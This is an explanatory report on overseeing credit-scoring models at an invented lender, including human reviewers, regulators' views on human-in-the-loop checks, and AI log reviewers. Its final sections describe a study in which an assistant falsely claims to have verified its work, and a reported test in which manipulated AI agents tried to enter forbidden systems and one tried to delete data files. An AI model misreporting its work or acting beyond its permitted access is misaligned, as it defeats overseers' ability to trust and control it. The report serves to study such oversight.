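A reviewer who challenges every file will catch every fault, so counting only the faults caught would be misleading. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI reviewers, avoids this problem by using signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a reviewer distinguishes faulty work from sound work (d′) and how readily the reviewer rejects any work (the criterion, c). d′ is z(share of faulty files challenged) − z(share of sound files challenged), where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve,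 and c is minus half the sum of the same two z values. A negative c means the reviewer leans towards rejection.

Suppose the lender tests its reviewers before and after a manager tells them to be stricter.

| | Faulty files challenged | Sound files challenged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 32 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| After | 36 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 1.81 | −0.38 |

The reviewers catch more faults, but they also challenge three times as many sound files. They have become more suspicious without becoming any better at telling the two apart. (The small fall in d′ could easily be chance.)

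The lender should measure the time to action from the start of the deviation. In the October case, 31 hours passed before the alert and another 90 minutes before the hold. Measuring from the alert would have left out 95% of the delay.

Many alerts should lead to no change, because some are false alarms. The number of cases staff close without looking into them matters more than the number that end without change. Suppose 45 of a year's 60 cases ended without change, and in 12 of those the person who closed the case had opened none of the underlying data. The validator reopens all 12. If a manager rewards fast closure, staff will close more cases without looking into them, which is presumably why the FSB suggests measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions.

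The FSB also suggests investigating people who always approve an AI agent's recommendations, and people who override them so often that the agent must be faulty. Both patterns are worth checking for in credit scoring, though a reviewer who agrees with a good model on easy files may be doing the job properly.

### Authority, independence and staff

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives the example of the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used for school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

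At the hypothetical lender, the validator can stop a release and can take a disagreement with the risk committee to the board. The FSB wants the people who monitor a system after launch to be different from those who designed it, and wants institutions to document who is responsible at each stage. Reviewers also need protection because, according to the EDPS, people may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. A manager should therefore judge an override by the evidence the reviewer had at the time.

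The work on the calendar would take about 60 hours a month, less than half of a full-time job. This assumes that the daily check takes 20 minutes, the monthly report two days, each quarterly review four days and the yearly comparison 15 days, and that there are 60 cases a year at four hours each. The reviewers spend another 210 hours a month on their 900 files.

Finding people with the right experience may become harder. Standard Chartered plans to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030 as it adopts AI, according to Insurance Journal. The FSB's final report, published in October, lists the loss of skills among the risks of AI, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Someone who has never decided on a loan without a model will struggle to tell when the model is wrong.

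### Models the lender can't see into

The FSB reports that when vendors keep a model's workings secret, some international banks ask for a standard summary of each model, require change notices in contracts, and check the vendor's release notes for new AI features that nobody at the bank has approved. If the vendor won't disclose enough, the bank can test the model more heavily before use, restrict it to less important decisions, or compare it with another model. It can also ask the vendor for an indemnity, although this protects the bank's money rather than applicants whom the model wrongly refused. If these measures don't reduce the risk enough, the FSB expects the bank to consider a more explainable model, even if it is less accurate.

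The invented lender could also send the same 200 fictional applications to its fraud-score vendor every month. If the scores change while the vendor still reports version 7, the lender has found an unannounced change. The test works only if the vendor's score depends solely on the data sent, so the lender has to ask the vendor about that first.

### Small lenders

According to DIGIT, the FSB's final report contains 12 voluntary practices and accepts lighter arrangements at smaller institutions. Some of the lender's calendar wouldn't work at a small scale anyway. With 300 applications a month instead of 10,000, a true adverse impact ratio of 0.70 could be measured anywhere from 0.55 to 0.89 in a single month. Over a year, the range narrows to 0.65 to 0.75. A small lender should move most of its statistics to the yearly review and keep the daily data check, which takes minutes and can find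 a broken field at a lender of any size.

A small lender also has an advantage over large ones, since one person could read all 300 files each month in about 70 hours. Independence is harder to arrange when two people run the whole credit department. An outside auditor can provide it, and the FSB mentions pooled audits, in which several institutions share the cost of examining one vendor. Small lenders that buy the same scorecard could do this and also combine their repayment data, if data protection law and their contracts allow it.

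### The dispute over the person in the loop

In February, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that industry participants saw traditional validation and controls coming under strain as generative and agentic AI moved into core processes. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that Bank of England and FSB executives consider checks on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage generative AI. The executives want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would for work done without AI.

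Insurance Journal reported the opposing view on the same day. Ruta Merkeviciute of the European Banking Authority said people should check the results of AI credit assessments at many points in the process, not only at the end. In her view, more complex models need more human control. Her colleague Alain Otaegui said banks should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop" even for tasks that AI could fully automate.

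The FSB's June report distinguishes a person *in* the loop, who approves every decision, from a person *on* the loop, who steps in periodically or when necessary. So Otaegui's minimum is compatible with much of what the doubters want. Merkeviciute's position is further from theirs, though they were discussing generative AI and her comments covered credit assessments, among other things.

The October fault supports those who doubt the value of reading individual files. It showed up only in a count of all the files, so a careful reviewer reading one file couldn't have noticed it. Application 48213 supports the other side, because a reviewer found a false entry in that applicant's file by reading a letter, and no chart would have revealed it.

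For ordinary credit scoring, responsibility for the process seems to matter more, if only because 9,100 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applications never reach a reviewer. But that responsibility can become a formality as easily as a reviewer's signature can. For example, the executive named as responsible may see only monthly averages.

The EDPS insists that adding a person must not become a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. Where people rely heavily on the system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it decided alone. The lender should treat its referral band the same way unless its tests show that reviewers catch errors there.

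The FSB's own report still lists human approval of every decision as one of six forms of oversight, along with a switch that halts the system and a route for customers to appeal decisions such as a refused loan. It also calls for overseers to have the ability, the authority and an incentive to intervene. A person is hardest to replace in appeals, since the applicant may know something that isn't in any record.

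### AI systems that write memos and read logs

Language models can draft a loan memo, which is the summary and recommendation that a reviewer signs. They can also search thousands of log entries for possible problems. The FSB calls this second use "AI-in-the-loop" and expects it to spread as institutions acquire more systems than people can monitor. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so US lenders must look elsewhere for standards on these tools.

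A language model may write in a memo that it checked the applicant's income against the payslip, even if it never did. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested how such claims affect a second AI system that reviews the work. They gave five language models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria. Half of the recommendations were correct, and the rest broke one criterion. The reviewing model saw customer reviews, including one that exposed the error. It was also given either no account of the assistant's steps or one of varying detail. The most detailed account falsely stated that the assistant had verified the criterion its recommendation broke.

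Across 4,551 judgments, the reviewing models caught 99.3% of errors without any account and 100% with the most elaborate one. However, more detailed accounts also led the models to reject correct work more often. In the most susceptible model, wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96%. Across all five models, each step up in detail raised the odds of a wrongful rejection by about 44%.

Those rates would make an AI useless for reviewing logs. If 100 of a month's 10,000 credit decisions were faulty and the AI flagged them all, it would also flag 5,742 sound decisions at a false-alarm rate of 58%, or 9,504 at 96%. Nobody knows whether restaurant choices predict behaviour on loan files, but a lender can run the same test on its own files, with and without the memo.

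How the evidence was displayed caused part of the problem. When the reviews didn't show which restaurant they described, that was the stated reason for about 60% of the false alarms. Adding the restaurant's name removed this reason and sharply reduced wrongful rejections, though the susceptible models still rejected more correct work as the accounts grew longer. In lending, the equivalent is to link each document to the applicant and the value it supports, as the payslip in application 48213 is linked to the corrected income.

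The effect was concentrated in three open-weight models, while two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, barely changed. A lender therefore has to repeat the test whenever it changes the reviewing model. The high catch rates also depended on the evidence of each error always being on the screen. The European bank discarded its loan officers' earlier attempts, so an AI reviewer would have found nothing in its official records.

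An AI that reads the audit trail also needs strict limits on what it can do with it. DIGIT reports a case from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that AI agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they were not permitted to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The invented lender gives its AI log reviewer read-only access and records every query the reviewer makes in a separate log.
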